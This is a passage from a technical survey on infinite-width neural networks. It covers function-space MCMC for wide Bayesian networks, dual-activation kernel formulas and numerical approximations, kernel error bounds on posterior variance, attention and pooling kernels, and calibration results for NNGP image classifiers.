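No power-law schedule for $T$ recovers both the mean and the variance of the Gaussian process posterior. Several earlier recipes set $T$ proportional to $1/m$, which can give the right variance but a mean with none of the prior's regularisation. Convergence is also slow near the boundaries. With $T$ proportional to $m^{-0.95}$, the variance fell to 0.29 around width 1,000 and rose only to 0.356 at the largest width, although its limit is 0.5. It is not known whether the same two scales appear in nonlinear or deeper networks, or whether gradient-based training would find these optimal solutions.

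### What a sampler gains from the limit

Markov chain Monte Carlo doesn't assume independence, but the usual versions work less well as networks widen. They propose a small random change to all the weights and accept or reject it, and with more weights the change must be smaller to have a reasonable chance of acceptance. In 2022 Hron and three co-authors found a way around this, using a change of variables that simplifies the posterior of wide networks. Given the hidden layers, the posterior of the last layer's weights is Gaussian with a known mean and covariance, so subtracting the mean and rescaling by the covariance turns these weights into independent standard Gaussians. As the width grows, the joint posterior of all the weights after this change converges to a standard Gaussian in KL divergence.

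Pezzetti, Favaro and Peluchetti (2025), in *Function-Space MCMC for Bayesian Wide Neural Networks*, combined this with a proposal designed for infinite-dimensional problems, the preconditioned Crank–Nicolson step. From the current transformed weights $\phi$ it proposes

$$\phi^*=\sqrt{1-\beta^2}\,\phi+\beta\,\xi,$$

where $\xi$ is fresh standard Gaussian noise and $\beta$ the step size. If $\phi$ is standard Gaussian, so is $\phi^*$, in any number of dimensions. The acceptance probability then depends only on how well two kernels explain the labels. One is the empirical NNGP kernel of the current network, computed from its last hidden layer, and the other is that of the proposed network. Both approach $K$ as the width grows, so the acceptance probability tends to one for any fixed step size below one.

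Pezzetti and colleagues tested the Crank–Nicolson sampler on 256 CIFAR-10 images, using networks with one hidden layer and widths from 512 to 8,192, and ran each chain for a million steps. Its acceptance rate rose steadily with width, while that of a standard Langevin sampler, which follows the gradient of the posterior, generally fell. At step sizes of 0.1 and 0.2, the number of effectively independent samples per step also rose with width. At 0.01, successive samples were so similar that the high acceptance rate was of little use. A version that adds gradient information did better in narrower networks but needed more computation.

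The sampler's gain is thus largest where it is least needed for prediction, since the acceptance rate approaches one for the same reason that the NNGP posterior becomes accurate. For 256 images, the exact NNGP formula requires only a 256-by-256 matrix. But because the sampler targets the finite network's posterior, it can measure the gap to the Gaussian process on datasets of hundreds of examples, far too many for rejection sampling.

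## Activation functions without a closed-form kernel

The kernels so far came from ReLU and erf, for which the Gaussian averages in the recursion have exact formulas. Many networks use an activation with no such formula, so its kernel requires numerical integration. The integration error affects the kernel matrix and, through it, the error bar.

### The dual activation and its exact formulas

We can write the dual activation of $\varphi$ as a function of the standard deviations $s$ and $s'$ and the correlation $\rho$ of its two Gaussian inputs $u$ and $v$:

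$$\kappa_\varphi(s,s',\rho)=\mathbb{E}[\varphi(u)\,\varphi(v)].$$

Computing the NNGP kernel requires only the dual activation $\kappa_\varphi$, while the NTK also requires $\kappa_{\varphi'}$, the dual activation of the derivative. Each layer requires one value of each function per pair of inputs, and each value is an integral over two variables, regardless of how many pixels an input has.

Han, Zandieh and colleagues compiled the known exact formulas and added new ones in *Fast Neural Kernel Embeddings for General Activations* (2022). Four of the shorter ones are below, where $r=ss'\rho$ is the covariance and $\theta=\arccos\rho$.

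| Activation | $\kappa_\varphi$ | $\kappa_{\varphi'}$ |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, $\max(0,t)$ | $\frac{ss'}{2\pi}\big(\sin\theta+(\pi-\theta)\cos\theta\big)$ | $\frac{\pi-\theta}{2\pi}$ |
| $\mathrm{erf}(t)$ | $\frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin\frac{2r}{\sqrt{(1+2s^2)(1+2s'^2)}}$ | $\frac{4}{\pi}\big((1+2s^2)(1+2s'^2)-4r^2\big)^{-1/2}$ |
| $\sin t$ | $e^{-(s^2+s'^2)/2}\sinh r$ | $e^{-(s^2+s'^2)/2}\cosh r$ |
| $e^{-t^2}$ | $\big((1+2s^2)(1+2s'^2)-4r^2\big)^{-1/2}$ | $4r\big((1+2s^2)(1+2s'^2)-4r^2\big)^{-3/2}$ |

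The list also includes leaky ReLU, powers of ReLU, exponentials, all polynomials, and two activations common in practice, GELU and ELU. GELU multiplies its input $t$ by the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below $t$. ELU returns $t$ for positive inputs and $e^t-1$ for negative ones.

The erf formula has a short derivation, using a method from *Lecture notes* (2026), a course on Gaussian processes and feature learning. Since $\mathrm{erf}(u)$ is the average of $\mathrm{sign}(\sqrt2\,u-z)$ over a standard Gaussian $z$, the dual activation is the average product of two signs. The variables inside the signs have variances $1+2s^2$ and $1+2s'^2$ and covariance $2r$. For any two centred Gaussians with correlation $\tau$, the average product of signs is $\frac2\pi\arcsin\tau$. At $s=s'=1$ and $\rho=0.5$, $\tau=1/3$ and the kernel value is $\frac2\pi\arcsin\frac13=0.2163$.

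Published formulas need checking. A second version of the erf formula, in the appendix of Han and colleagues, is missing two factors of 2 under the square root and gives 0.333 for the same inputs. The mistake shows at $\rho=1$, where the formula gives an average of exactly 1 for $\mathrm{erf}(u)^2$. The average must be below 1 because erf always lies strictly between $-1$ and $1$.

Tanh and SiLU, which is $t/(1+e^{-t})$, are missing from the list, and neither appears to have gained a formula since. In 2026, *First Learn, Then Memorize* (2026) still leaves the tanh kernel as an expectation, and *Correlation flow governs learning at criticality* (2026) illustrates a theory for a broader class of activations with sine, whose kernel has an analytical form. New formulas do keep appearing for other cases. *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes* (2025) gives one for erf with fixed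 biases, which shift the Gaussian inputs away from mean zero. (Random Gaussian biases only add a constant to the kernel and need no new formula.)

*An Application of the Holonomic Gradient Method to the Neural Tangent Kernel* (Sakoda and Takayama, 2024) partly explains the gap. The method applies to any activation that satisfies a linear differential equation with polynomial coefficients, as ReLU, GELU and ELU do. The dual activation then also satisfies a system of linear differential equations, which computer algebra can derive. A numerical solver starts at uncorrelated inputs, where the double integral splits into two single integrals, and solves the equations from there to the required covariance. For a polynomial multiplied by a step function, the system has an exact solution in terms of hypergeometric functions. The method fails for the sigmoid $1/(1+e^{-t})$, which has infinitely many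 poles in the complex plane, because a solution of a linear differential equation with polynomial coefficients has only finitely many. It also fails for tanh, which is a shifted and rescaled sigmoid, and for SiLU, which is $t$ times a sigmoid. The kernels of these activations could still have a closed form of some other kind.

One option is to replace the activation with a similar function whose kernel has a closed form. Han and colleagues propose replacing the sigmoid with $\frac12\big(\mathrm{erf}(t/2.402)+1\big)$. The other option is to keep the activation and approximate the integral that defines its kernel.

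### Interpolation from a precomputed table

Lee and colleagues needed a tanh kernel for their 2017 experiments, and they computed it from a lookup table in four steps.

1. Rescale all the inputs to the same length. At every layer all inputs then have the same variance, so the table needs only two axes, variance and correlation.
2. Lay out 501 evenly spaced values of $u$, 501 variances from 0 to 100, and 500 correlations between $-1$ and $1$.
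3. For each variance and correlation, average $\varphi(u_a)\varphi(u_b)$ over all pairs of values of $u$, weighting each pair by its Gaussian density and dividing by the sum of the weights. Correlation exactly 1 has a separate table, because the two-variable density does not exist there.
4. For each pair of inputs and each layer, read off the kernel by linear interpolation along both axes.

The table took 440 to 460 seconds to compute on 6 processors and was reused in every later experiment. Building the kernel matrix for 50,000 images of handwritten digits took 90 to 140 seconds per layer on 64 processors, less than the 180 to 220 seconds needed to solve the linear system. Computing the integrals separately for each of the 2.5 billion pairs of images would have required about 10,000 times as many evaluations per layer as the whole table did.

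Lee and colleagues plotted the interpolated ReLU kernel against the exact one at ten depths. The two agreed closely, but the paper gives no numerical error. We can estimate one from the spacing of the correlation grid, which is about 0.004. For the scaled ReLU at unit variance, the exact kernel is convex between correlations 0.996 and 1, so the straight line between its endpoints is too high, by about 0.00001 in the middle. Whether an error this small matters depends on the observation noise.

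### Quadrature with and without a kink

Gauss–Hermite quadrature replaces a Gaussian average by a weighted sum over a few well-chosen points. Take $q$ points $z_i$ with weights $p_i$ that sum to one; the points are the roots of the $q$th Hermite polynomial, a standard family that the next method also uses. Writing $v$ as a part proportional to $u$ plus an independent part gives

$$\kappa_\varphi(s,s',\rho)\approx\sum_{i=1}^{q}\sum_{j=1}^{q}p_i\,p_j\;\varphi(s z_i)\;\varphi\big(s'\rho z_i+s'\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,z_j\big).$$

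With $q=2$ the points are $-1$ and $1$, each with weight one half. For erf at unit variance and correlation 0.5, the sum is 0.232, while the exact value is 0.2163. Three points per axis give 0.191 and four give 0.225, so the first few approximations alternate between too high and too low.

Han and colleagues measured this error for six activations with exact kernels. It fell exponentially with $q$ for the smooth ones (sine, Gaussian, erf and GELU), but only as a power of $q$ for ReLU and the absolute value, which have a kink at zero. On a subset of CIFAR-10, the kernels from quadrature classified almost exactly as well as the exact ones for GELU and erf. The match was clearly worse only for the NTK of a ReLU network with one hidden layer. Quadrature also let them compare tanh and the sigmoid with other activations. In all three architectures they tried, the kernels for tanh, the sigmoid and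 erf classified worse than those for activations shaped like ReLU.

The kink causes trouble because the product $\varphi(u)\varphi(v)$ has creases along the lines $u=0$ and $v=0$, which the quadrature points ignore. Holzmüller and Schölpple (2026), in *Beyond ReLU*, avoid the creases by treating the four quadrants between these lines separately. For unit variances they write

$$u=\sigma_xX+\sigma_yY,\qquad v=\sigma_xX-\sigma_yY,\qquad \sigma_x=\sqrt{\tfrac{1+\rho}{2}},\quad \sigma_y=\sqrt{\tfrac{1-\rho}{2}},$$

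with $X$ and $Y$ independent standard Gaussians. The quadrant where $u$ and $v$ are both positive becomes a wedge around the positive $X$ axis. They cut the wedge into a triangle and a rectangle, drop the far region, where the density is negligible, and stretch each piece onto a standard rectangle. The integrand is smooth on each piece, so Gauss–Legendre quadrature, the standard rule for smooth functions on an interval, works well along both axes.

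With 50 by 50 points on each piece, each kernel value takes 20,000 evaluations. Holzmüller and Schölpple did not measure the integral's error. However, the eigenvalues of the kernels they computed this way for ReLU-like activations fall at the rate their theory predicts, which is indirect evidence that the integral is accurate.

### Hermite expansion

The Hermite polynomials are $h_0=1$, $h_1=t$, $h_2=t^2-1$, $h_3=t^3-3t$ and so on. For standard Gaussians $u$ and $v$ with correlation $\rho$, the average of $h_i(u)h_j(v)$ is $j!\,\rho^j$ if $i=j$ and zero otherwise. So if $\varphi=\sum_j c_jh_j$, then

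$$\kappa_\varphi(1,1,\rho)=\sum_{j=0}^{\infty}c_j^2\,j!\,\rho^j.$$

Each coefficient $c_j$ is an integral over one variable, and we compute it only once for all pairs of inputs. Stopping the series at degree $q$ approximates the kernel by a polynomial in $\rho$. Han and colleagues extended the method to inputs of any length by letting the coefficients depend on the length.

For erf, the series is $\frac2\pi\big(x+\frac{x^3}{6}+\frac{3x^5}{40}+\dots\big)$ with $x=2\rho/3$. The table shows this series applied, without a scaling factor, to the two inputs sixty degrees apart from the ReLU worked example. The last column is the posterior variance at the test input after one noiseless observation at the other input.

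| Degree | $K(x_1,x_*)$ | $K(x_*,x_*)$ | $\dot K(x_1,x_*)$ | Posterior variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2122 | 0.4244 | 0.4244 | 0.318 |
| 3 | 0.2161 | 0.4559 | 0.4480 | 0.353 |
| 5 | 0.2163 | 0.4621 | 0.4500 | 0.361 |
| Exact | 0.2163 | 0.4646 | 0.4502 | 0.364 |

At degree 5 the kernel between the two inputs is correct to four decimals, but the prior variance is still off by 0.0025 because the omitted powers of $\rho$ are largest at $\rho=1$. The error bar is too small at every degree. For inputs of length one, each omitted term $c_j^2\,j!\,\rho^j$ is itself a valid kernel, so the truncated kernel gives every weighted sum of function values a variance no larger than the exact kernel does. The posterior variance is the minimum of such a variance plus a noise term, so truncation cannot raise it in a network with one hidden layer.

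Han and colleagues proved error bounds for general activations. If $\varphi$ has $k$ well-behaved derivatives, the error falls at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{k\,q^{k-1}}$. For ReLU and inputs of length one, the bound is $\sqrt{2/q}$, or 0.32 at degree 20. We summed the omitted terms at $\rho=1$ and found that the actual error at that degree is at most 0.0005, so the ReLU bound is much too loose to help in choosing $q$.

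### Sampling and automatic differentiation

Simulation can estimate the kernel without any analysis of the activation, by averaging $\varphi(w_i\cdot x)\varphi(w_i\cdot x')$ over $m$ random weight vectors $w_i$. This average is the kernel of a random network with one hidden layer of width $m$. For the scaled ReLU at a unit-length input, the estimate has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{5/m}$, so reducing this to 0.001 takes five million neurons. Han and colleagues compared sampling with Hermite expansion on 1,000 random inputs with 256 components. For the same running time, the expansion was more accurate for all six activations they tested.

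Estimating the kernel by sampling finite networks can also be biased when the networks are deep. *Finite-Width Neural Tangent Kernels from Feynman Diagrams* (2025) compares finite networks with the infinite-width kernels. For leaky ReLU, the kernel of an input with itself is on average exact at any finite width, while for GELU it approaches the limit only as the width grows. With ReLU or leaky ReLU, the variance in one layer is proportional to the variance in the layer below, so random fluctuations average out. With GELU this relation is nonlinear, so the average over fluctuating variances differs from the value at the average variance. Averaging many finite GELU networks therefore removes the random variation but leaves a bias. Sampling each layer separately, with the kernel of the layer below at its infinite-width limit, avoids this bias.

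Every method so far gives $\kappa_\varphi$, and the NTK still needs $\kappa_{\varphi'}$. We could repeat the whole computation with $\varphi'$, but Han and colleagues proved that under mild growth conditions one derivative is enough:

$$\kappa_{\varphi'}(s,s',\rho)=\frac{1}{ss'}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial\rho}\,\kappa_\varphi(s,s',\rho).$$

The identity holds because the derivative of the Gaussian density with respect to the covariance equals its mixed second derivative in $u$ and $v$, and integration by parts moves those two derivatives onto $\varphi(u)$ and $\varphi(v)$. Automatic differentiation of the formula for $\kappa_\varphi$ therefore gives $\kappa_{\varphi'}$, the other kernel needed for the NTK. This supplied the missing kernel for GELU and ELU. The method also works when the activation is unknown, as with the normalised Gaussian kernel $ss'e^{\rho-1}$.

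However, differentiation magnifies errors. In the erf table, the degree-3 approximation is off by 0.0002 in $K(x_1,x_*)$ and by 0.0022 in $\dot K(x_1,x_*)$. A linearly interpolated table gives a less accurate derivative, since its slope in $\rho$ is constant within each cell and jumps at the edges.

Most users get these methods from Neural Tangents, an open-source library that computes NNGP kernels and NTKs layer by layer. It includes the exact formulas as well as the functions *Elementwise* and *ElementwiseNumerical*. *Elementwise* takes a dual activation and differentiates it automatically, while *ElementwiseNumerical* applies Gauss–Hermite quadrature to any activation.

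### What a kernel error does to the error bar

Suppose that the computed kernel matrix of the test input and the $N$ training inputs is $K_{\text{joint}}+E$, where $E$ is the error. Let $|E|$ be the largest absolute eigenvalue of $E$, $v$ the correct posterior variance and $\hat v$ the computed one. Let $a$ be the best weights on the labels for the correct kernel. By the minimum-variance identity, they also give an upper bound on the computed variance, so

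$$\hat v\;\le\;v+\begin{pmatrix}1&-a^\top\end{pmatrix}E\begin{pmatrix}1\\-a\end{pmatrix}\;\le\;v+|E|\,(1+|a|^2).$$

The correct variance $v$ includes the term $\lambda|a|^2$ and is at most the prior variance $k=K(x_*,x_*)$. Hence $|a|^2\le k/\lambda$ and

$$\hat v-v\;\le\;|E|\Big(1+\frac{k}{\lambda}\Big).$$

Swapping the two kernels gives the same bound on the decrease, with the computed prior variance in place of $k$, provided the computed matrix is still positive semidefinite.

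Errors in the kernel can do the most harm when the noise is low. With $k=1$ and $\lambda=0.1$, an error of 0.001 can raise the variance by at most 0.011. With $\lambda=0.0001$ the bound is 10, which is too large to be useful. The bound also gets looser with more data, because an error of up to $\epsilon$ in every entry allows $|E|$ to be as large as $(N+1)\epsilon$.

The magnification is large when the predictor has to extrapolate. Let $g$ and $h$ be independent standard Gaussians, and let the function equal $g$ at one training input, $g+0.1h$ at the other and $g+h$ at the test input. Two noiseless labels determine $g$ and $h$, so the posterior variance is zero, but the predictor must multiply the small difference between the labels by ten. If the computed kernel is too large by 0.001 in the two diagonal entries for the training inputs, the variance rises from 0 to 0.15. With label noise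 of variance 0.01, the predictor gives the labels smaller weights, and the same error raises the variance only from 0.606 to 0.625.

Lee and colleagues set $\lambda=10^{-10}$ by default. With $k=1$, the interpolation error of 0.00001 estimated above would then give a bound of 100,000. They multiplied $\lambda$ by ten whenever the routine that solves the linear system failed, which happens when errors or rounding leave the matrix with an eigenvalue that is not clearly positive. So in some runs they chose the noise level for numerical stability. An interpolated table and Gauss–Hermite quadrature can both produce negative eigenvalues because they approximate each entry separately. A truncated Hermite series cannot produce them when the inputs have equal length, and neither can sampling with the same random weights for all inputs.

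### Sketching and its cost

Even when kernel entries can be computed accurately, there may be too many to compute. For convolutional networks, which process an image patch by patch, each entry requires a dual activation for every pair of pixel positions, or over a million pairs for two CIFAR-10 images. Han and colleagues report that it took about 151 GPU hours to compute the exact 60,000-by-60,000 NTK matrix of a five-layer convolutional network, which classifies 86–87% of test images correctly.

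Sketching computes a vector $\psi(x)$ for each input such that $\psi(x)\cdot\psi(x')$ approximates the kernel, then fits an ordinary linear regression on these vectors, so it never forms the kernel matrix. After a polynomial expansion, the kernel is a sum of powers $\rho^j$. Each power is the inner product of two very long vectors whose entries are all products of $j$ input components. A fast random projection shortens these vectors while nearly preserving their inner products.

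For the normalised Gaussian kernel, a degree-8 sketch took about 1.4 GPU hours, 106 times less than the exact computation, and reached 78.13% accuracy, which is eight or nine percentage points lower. A ReLU sketch with the same running time reached 75.56%. Computing an exact kernel on fewer images also reduces both running time and accuracy. A 20,000-by-20,000 matrix took 16.8 GPU hours and gave about 77%, so the Gaussian sketch is about 12 times faster at similar accuracy.

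Han and colleagues name problems where uncertainty is critical as an application, but they measured only accuracy. Their theory has a consequence for error bars all the same. For fully connected networks with kernels of the form $|x||x'|$ times a function of the correlation, they proved that a large enough sketch satisfies, with high probability,

$$(1-\epsilon)(K+\lambda I)\;\preceq\;\hat K+\lambda I\;\preceq\;(1+\epsilon)(K+\lambda I),$$

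where $\hat K$ is the sketched matrix and $A\preceq B$ means that $B-A$ has no negative eigenvalue. Apply this to the joint matrix of test and training inputs. Since the vector $(1,-a)$ has squared length $1+|a|^2$, the forecast variance $v+\lambda$ is the minimum over $a$ of the quadratic form of $K_{\text{joint}}+\lambda I$. The sketch therefore changes $v+\lambda$ by a factor between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$. The factor $1/\lambda$ from the earlier bound is gone, but the price reappears in the size of the sketch. Its required length grows with the trace of $K(K+\lambda I)^{-1}$, roughly the number of independent directions in which the data outweigh the noise, and this number rises as $\lambda$ falls.

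### Attention, pooling and normalisation

Some network operations do not act on one neuron at a time, so their kernels need a different average. Softmax attention, the central operation of language models, replaces each position in a sequence with a weighted average over all positions. The weights come from a score for each pair of positions, the inner product of two random projections of the inputs. Hron and three co-authors extended the infinite-width theory to attention in 2020.

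As the projections widen, the scores converge to Gaussian variables and do not settle to constants. The attention weights thus stay random in the limit, and the output of a single attention head is a mixture of Gaussians with different covariances. Summing many independent heads, scaled like the neurons of a wide layer, restores the central limit theorem and gives a Gaussian process. Its kernel between position $i$ of one sequence and position $j$ of another is

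$$\sum_{b,b'}\mathbb{E}\big[A_{ib}\,A'_{jb'}\big]\,K(x_b,x'_{b'}),$$

where $A$ and $A'$ are the two sequences' random attention weights. For two texts of 100 tokens the expectation runs over 200 correlated Gaussian scores. A quadrature grid is hopeless in 200 dimensions, which leaves sampling. If we drop the softmax and use the raw scores as weights, the expectation becomes a product of two kernel values, and the formula is exact.

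Pooling combines neighbouring positions in an image. Average pooling is linear, so the kernel after pooling is the average of the kernel over all pairs of positions, and no new integral arises. Max-pooling takes the largest value, and the kernel after it is the expected product of two maxima. For two positions there is still an exact formula, because $\max(z_1,z_2)=\frac12(z_1+z_2)+\frac12|z_1-z_2|$. The expected products of a sum and an absolute difference vanish by symmetry, so what remains is

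$$\tfrac14\,\mathbb{E}\big[(z_1+z_2)(z_1'+z_2')\big]+\tfrac14\,\mathbb{E}\big[|z_1-z_2|\,|z_1'-z_2'|\big].$$

The first term is a sum of kernel values, and the second is the dual activation of the absolute value, which is on Han and colleagues' list. This method does not extend to the usual window of two by two pixels, because the maximum over that window is a maximum of two maxima, which are not Gaussian, and the expectation involves eight variables.

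Layer normalisation is a simpler case, which Holzmüller and Schölpple sketch for a network that rescales each layer's vector of activations to a fixed length. In a wide layer, the length before rescaling is almost the same for every random draw of the weights at a given input, since its square is an average over many neurons. Dividing by it turns the NNGP kernel into $K(x,x')/\sqrt{K(x,x)K(x',x')}$, up to a constant. If the last hidden layer is normalised this way, the prior variance is the same at every input. For inputs of equal length, the normalisation only multiplies the kernel by a constant.

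### Smoothness of the functions

The activation also determines how rough the random functions are, and therefore how fast an error bar grows away from the data. Holzmüller and Schölpple worked this out for activations that are smooth everywhere except possibly at zero. They define an activation's smoothness $\sigma$ as the lowest order of derivative that jumps at zero. It is 0 for a step function, 1 for ReLU and leaky ReLU, 2 for the standard ELU, and infinite for tanh, GELU and SiLU.

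For inputs on a sphere and networks with random biases, they proved that an activation of finite smoothness $\sigma\ge1$ gives kernels equivalent to Matérn kernels, a standard family for Gaussian processes whose order sets how rough the functions are. At every depth, the order is $\sigma+\frac12$ for the NNGP kernel and $\sigma-\frac12$ for the NTK. ReLU has $\sigma=1$, so functions drawn from the ReLU network's prior have about one and a half derivatives, counting fractional orders. Functions drawn from a Gaussian process with the ReLU NTK as its covariance have only half a derivative, like the path of a random walk with tiny steps. The result for drawn functions is narrower than the one for kernels, and for the ReLU network's prior it covers only inputs with two or three components.

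The half-derivative difference affects the error bars. For a network with one hidden layer of scaled ReLU neurons and one noiseless observation, the posterior variance at a small angle $\theta$ (in radians) from the training input, divided by the prior variance, is about $\theta^2$ for the NNGP kernel and $\theta/\pi$ for the NTK. At an angle of 0.01, these fractions are 0.0001 and 0.003, so the NTK-GP's posterior variance is about thirty times as large relative to its prior.

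Smooth activations have the opposite problem. For tanh, GELU or SiLU, the kernel's eigenvalues decay faster than any power law, so kernel matrices are nearly singular. Quadrature is most accurate for these activations, but their kernel matrices also have the smallest eigenvalues, which errors can easily disturb. A realistic noise level therefore matters more.

A fixed-depth network with a polynomial activation can represent only polynomials up to some degree, which finitely many coefficients determine. Enough noiseless data therefore reduce the posterior variance to zero at every input, even far from the training data. Truncating an activation's Hermite series causes the same problem, because it replaces the activation with a polynomial. For example, truncating the series for erf at degree 1 gives a kernel that describes only linear functions. If inputs have two components, noiseless labels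 at two linearly independent inputs then leave no uncertainty anywhere, whereas the exact erf kernel still gives a positive variance at other inputs.

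## Image classifiers built from the NNGP kernel

The GP formulas assume that labels are numbers with Gaussian noise, but an image classifier has to choose among categories and give a probability for its choice. Adlam, Lee and colleagues (2020) carried out the first extensive test of NNGP uncertainty on this task in *Exploring the Uncertainty Properties of Neural Networks' Implicit Priors*. They replaced networks with their infinite-width limits and checked the resulting probabilities on ordinary test images, corrupted images and images from other datasets.

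### Classification needs a sampler

A network classifier has one output, or logit, for each class, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their sum. In the infinite-width limit the ten logits of a ten-class network are independent Gaussian processes with the same kernel $K$. Adlam and colleagues kept the softmax, so that their model has the same form as an ordinary classifier. If $F$ collects the logits at the training and test images, its posterior is

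$$p(F\mid D)\;\propto\;\mathcal N(F;0,K)\prod_{i=1}^N \mathrm{softmax}(F_i)_{y_i}.$$

Hron and colleagues proved that the posterior of a wide BNN converges to the posterior under the NNGP prior. With a softmax likelihood, which is not Gaussian, this limiting posterior has no closed form, so we have to sample from it. With 45,000 training images and ten classes, the sampler has to work in 450,000 dimensions.

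The classifiers use elliptical slice sampling, which takes advantage of the Gaussian prior. The sampler draws a fresh sample $\nu$ from the prior and combines it with the current logits $F$ to propose $F\cos\alpha+\nu\sin\alpha$ for a random angle $\alpha$. This is the Crank–Nicolson step with $\beta=\sin\alpha$, so acceptance depends only on the likelihood. The sampler picks a random threshold below the current likelihood. If the proposal's likelihood is below the threshold, the sampler narrows the range of angles around the current point and tries again, so there is no step size to tune. The predicted probability of a class is its softmax value averaged over the samples.

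After a one-off factorisation of the kernel matrix, each draw of $\nu$ takes on the order of a billion multiplications per class. For this reason, Adlam and colleagues tested the softmax model only with fully connected networks and with convolutional networks that have no pooling and at most two layers, and did not test it with the most accurate neural kernels.

### Calibration on clean, foggy and unfamiliar images

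Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence, the probability of the chosen class, and accuracy, taken over bins of predictions with similar confidence and weighted by bin size. A classifier that assigns 10% to each of ten classes has an ECE of zero on balanced data, so useless predictions can have a low ECE. The Brier score, the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the true label, also rewards accuracy. It is 0 for a perfect prediction and 0.9 for the uniform one.

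Adlam and colleagues first tuned the kernel's settings, such as depth and weight variances, in 250 trials. They gave the finite network the same settings and tuned only its width, learning rate and training time. As a check, they then tuned everything for the network separately. The results for the convolutional design on CIFAR-10 are these:

| Test images | Measure | Network, kernel's settings | Network, own settings | NNGP |
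|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Accuracy | 57.6% | 63.2% | 60.9% |
| Clean | ECE | 0.283 | 0.265 | 0.031 |
| Clean | Brier score | 0.685 | 0.605 | 0.519 |
| Heaviest fog | Accuracy | 28.7% | 30.1% | 28.9% |
| Heaviest fog | ECE | 0.420 | 0.472 | 0.134 |
| Heaviest fog | Brier score | 1.052 | 1.104 | 0.846 |
| House numbers | Mean confidence | 71.8% | 79.4% | 46.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | Mean confidence | 81.2% | 84.7% | 47.4% |

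The network did worse than the NNGP on every measure when it used the kernel's settings. With its own settings, it was more accurate than the NNGP but still poorly calibrated. On images with heavy fog, its Brier score was worse than if it had assigned equal probability to all ten classes. The fully connected NNGP was more accurate than the corresponding network (51.8% against 48.7%) and better calibrated (ECE of 0.072 against 0.209).

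The last two rows cover images that belong to none of the ten classes. The NNGP's mean confidence fell from between 58% and 64% on clean images to about 47% on these. The range for clean images follows from the accuracy and the ECE, because mean confidence cannot differ from accuracy by more than the ECE. Confidence should fall on unfamiliar images, but ideally to much closer to 10%, the confidence of a uniform prediction over ten classes.

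Adlam and colleagues concluded that training partly causes a network's overconfidence, since the prior implied by its random weights gives much better calibrated results under exact Bayesian updating. The comparison supports this for small networks with accuracy near 60%. The baseline was a single network without temperature scaling, a correction that takes little compute and divides all logits by one number fitted on held-out images.

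### Treating classes as numbers

A faster route treats classification as ten regressions, with target 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The exact formulas then apply, but they return a Gaussian for each class instead of probabilities. Adlam and colleagues took the probability of class $i$ to be the chance that its value is the largest when all ten are drawn from their Gaussians. With two classes this is

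$$p(1)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_1-\mu_2}{\sqrt{2}\,s}\right),$$

where $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are the posterior means, $s$ is the standard deviation and $\Phi$ is the Gaussian cumulative distribution function. A single $s$ is enough because the posterior variance does not depend on the labels, and so is the same for every class. With means of 0.6 and 0.2, the first class gets 92% if $s=0.2$ and 68% if $s=0.6$. This confidence is a heuristic, not the posterior of any classification model.

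The classifiers were tested on CIFAR-10 images with many kinds of artificial corruption at five strengths. The median expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.046 for the convolutional kernel, 0.039 for the fully connected kernel and 0.052 for the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, a standard kernel that depends only on the distance between two images. Median accuracy was 65.9%, 56.1% and 56.6%, respectively. So the neural kernels had little advantage in calibration, and convolution mainly improved accuracy. Under severe corruption, the convolutional kernel had a better ECE and Brier score than every method in an earlier benchmark by Ovadia and colleagues, including deep ensembles (several networks trained from different random starts). The comparison leaves out stronger baselines that had appeared by the time of publication.

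A softmax of the posterior mean, which ignores the variance, was poorly calibrated until temperature scaling made it competitive. Much of the benefit of the error bars on this task may therefore come from their overall size rather than from how they vary between images.

The NNGP had the lowest prediction error, or tied for the lowest, on five of eight small tabular regression datasets. By log-likelihood, which also measures the quality of the error bars, the NNGP came first on two datasets and the RBF kernel on three.

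### A kernel on top of pretrained features

To get modern accuracy, Adlam and colleagues passed each image through EfficientNet-B3, a convolutional network trained on the much larger ImageNet collection, and used its features $g(x)$ as inputs to a fully connected NNGP, with kernel $K(g(x),g(x'))$. This kernel takes little compute because the features form a plain vector. The model does not account for uncertainty about the features, so it is no longer the limit of a BNN.

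The next table gives medians over all corruptions of CIFAR-10. The first five methods keep the pretrained features fixed, and the last two start from a network whose weights were all retrained on CIFAR-10.

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained last layers | 80.2% | 0.160 | 0.351 |
| The same with temperature scaling | 80.2% | 0.030 | 0.281 |
| Ensemble of last layers | 81.2% | 0.154 | 0.331 |
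| Ensemble, dropout and temperature scaling | 81.3% | 0.028 | 0.265 |
| NNGP | 81.3% | 0.025 | 0.271 |
| Retrained network | 89.4% | 0.015 | 0.155 |
| NNGP on the retrained network | 89.6% | 0.022 | 0.153 |

Dropout here means switching off random neurons at prediction time and averaging the results. The NNGP clearly beat the uncorrected last layers and matched the best combination of corrections. Its advantage over that combination was larger under the worst corruptions, where the upper quartile of its ECE was 0.044, compared with 0.079. But temperature scaling alone, which fits a single number, removed most of the calibration error. After retraining, the ordinary network was better calibrated at the median than the NNGP built on it.

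An RBF kernel on the same features did almost as well as the NNGP kernel, so most of the benefit comes from using a Gaussian process as the last stage, not from the choice of kernel. In another experiment, an ensemble of five full networks trained from scratch had better median accuracy (86.6% against 83.4%) and Brier score (0.210 against 0.241) than the NNGP, but the NNGP had lower ECE (0.017 against 0.066).

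### How accurate are infinite networks?

*Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks* (Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues, 2020) compared the accuracy of finite networks and their kernels in much more detail. It used a fully connected network with three layers of 2,048 neurons and two convolutional networks with eight layers of 512 channels. Only one of the convolutional networks averages its last layer over all image positions (pooling). All three were ReLU networks trained with squared loss, which makes the kernel formulas exact in the infinite-width limit. The baseline used a small learning rate and no regularisation, as the theory requires. The accuracies below are for the NTK parametrisation on CIFAR-10, in per cent.

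| | Fully connected | Convolutional, no pooling | Convolutional, pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network, baseline | 46.2 | 60.7 | 80.6 |
| Large learning rate | 48.1 | 60.7 | 82.4 |
| Weight decay | 54.3 | 61.3 | 81.2 |
| Weight decay and early stopping | 54.3 | 75.9 | 81.2 |
| All three | 55.4 | 77.5 | 82.4 |
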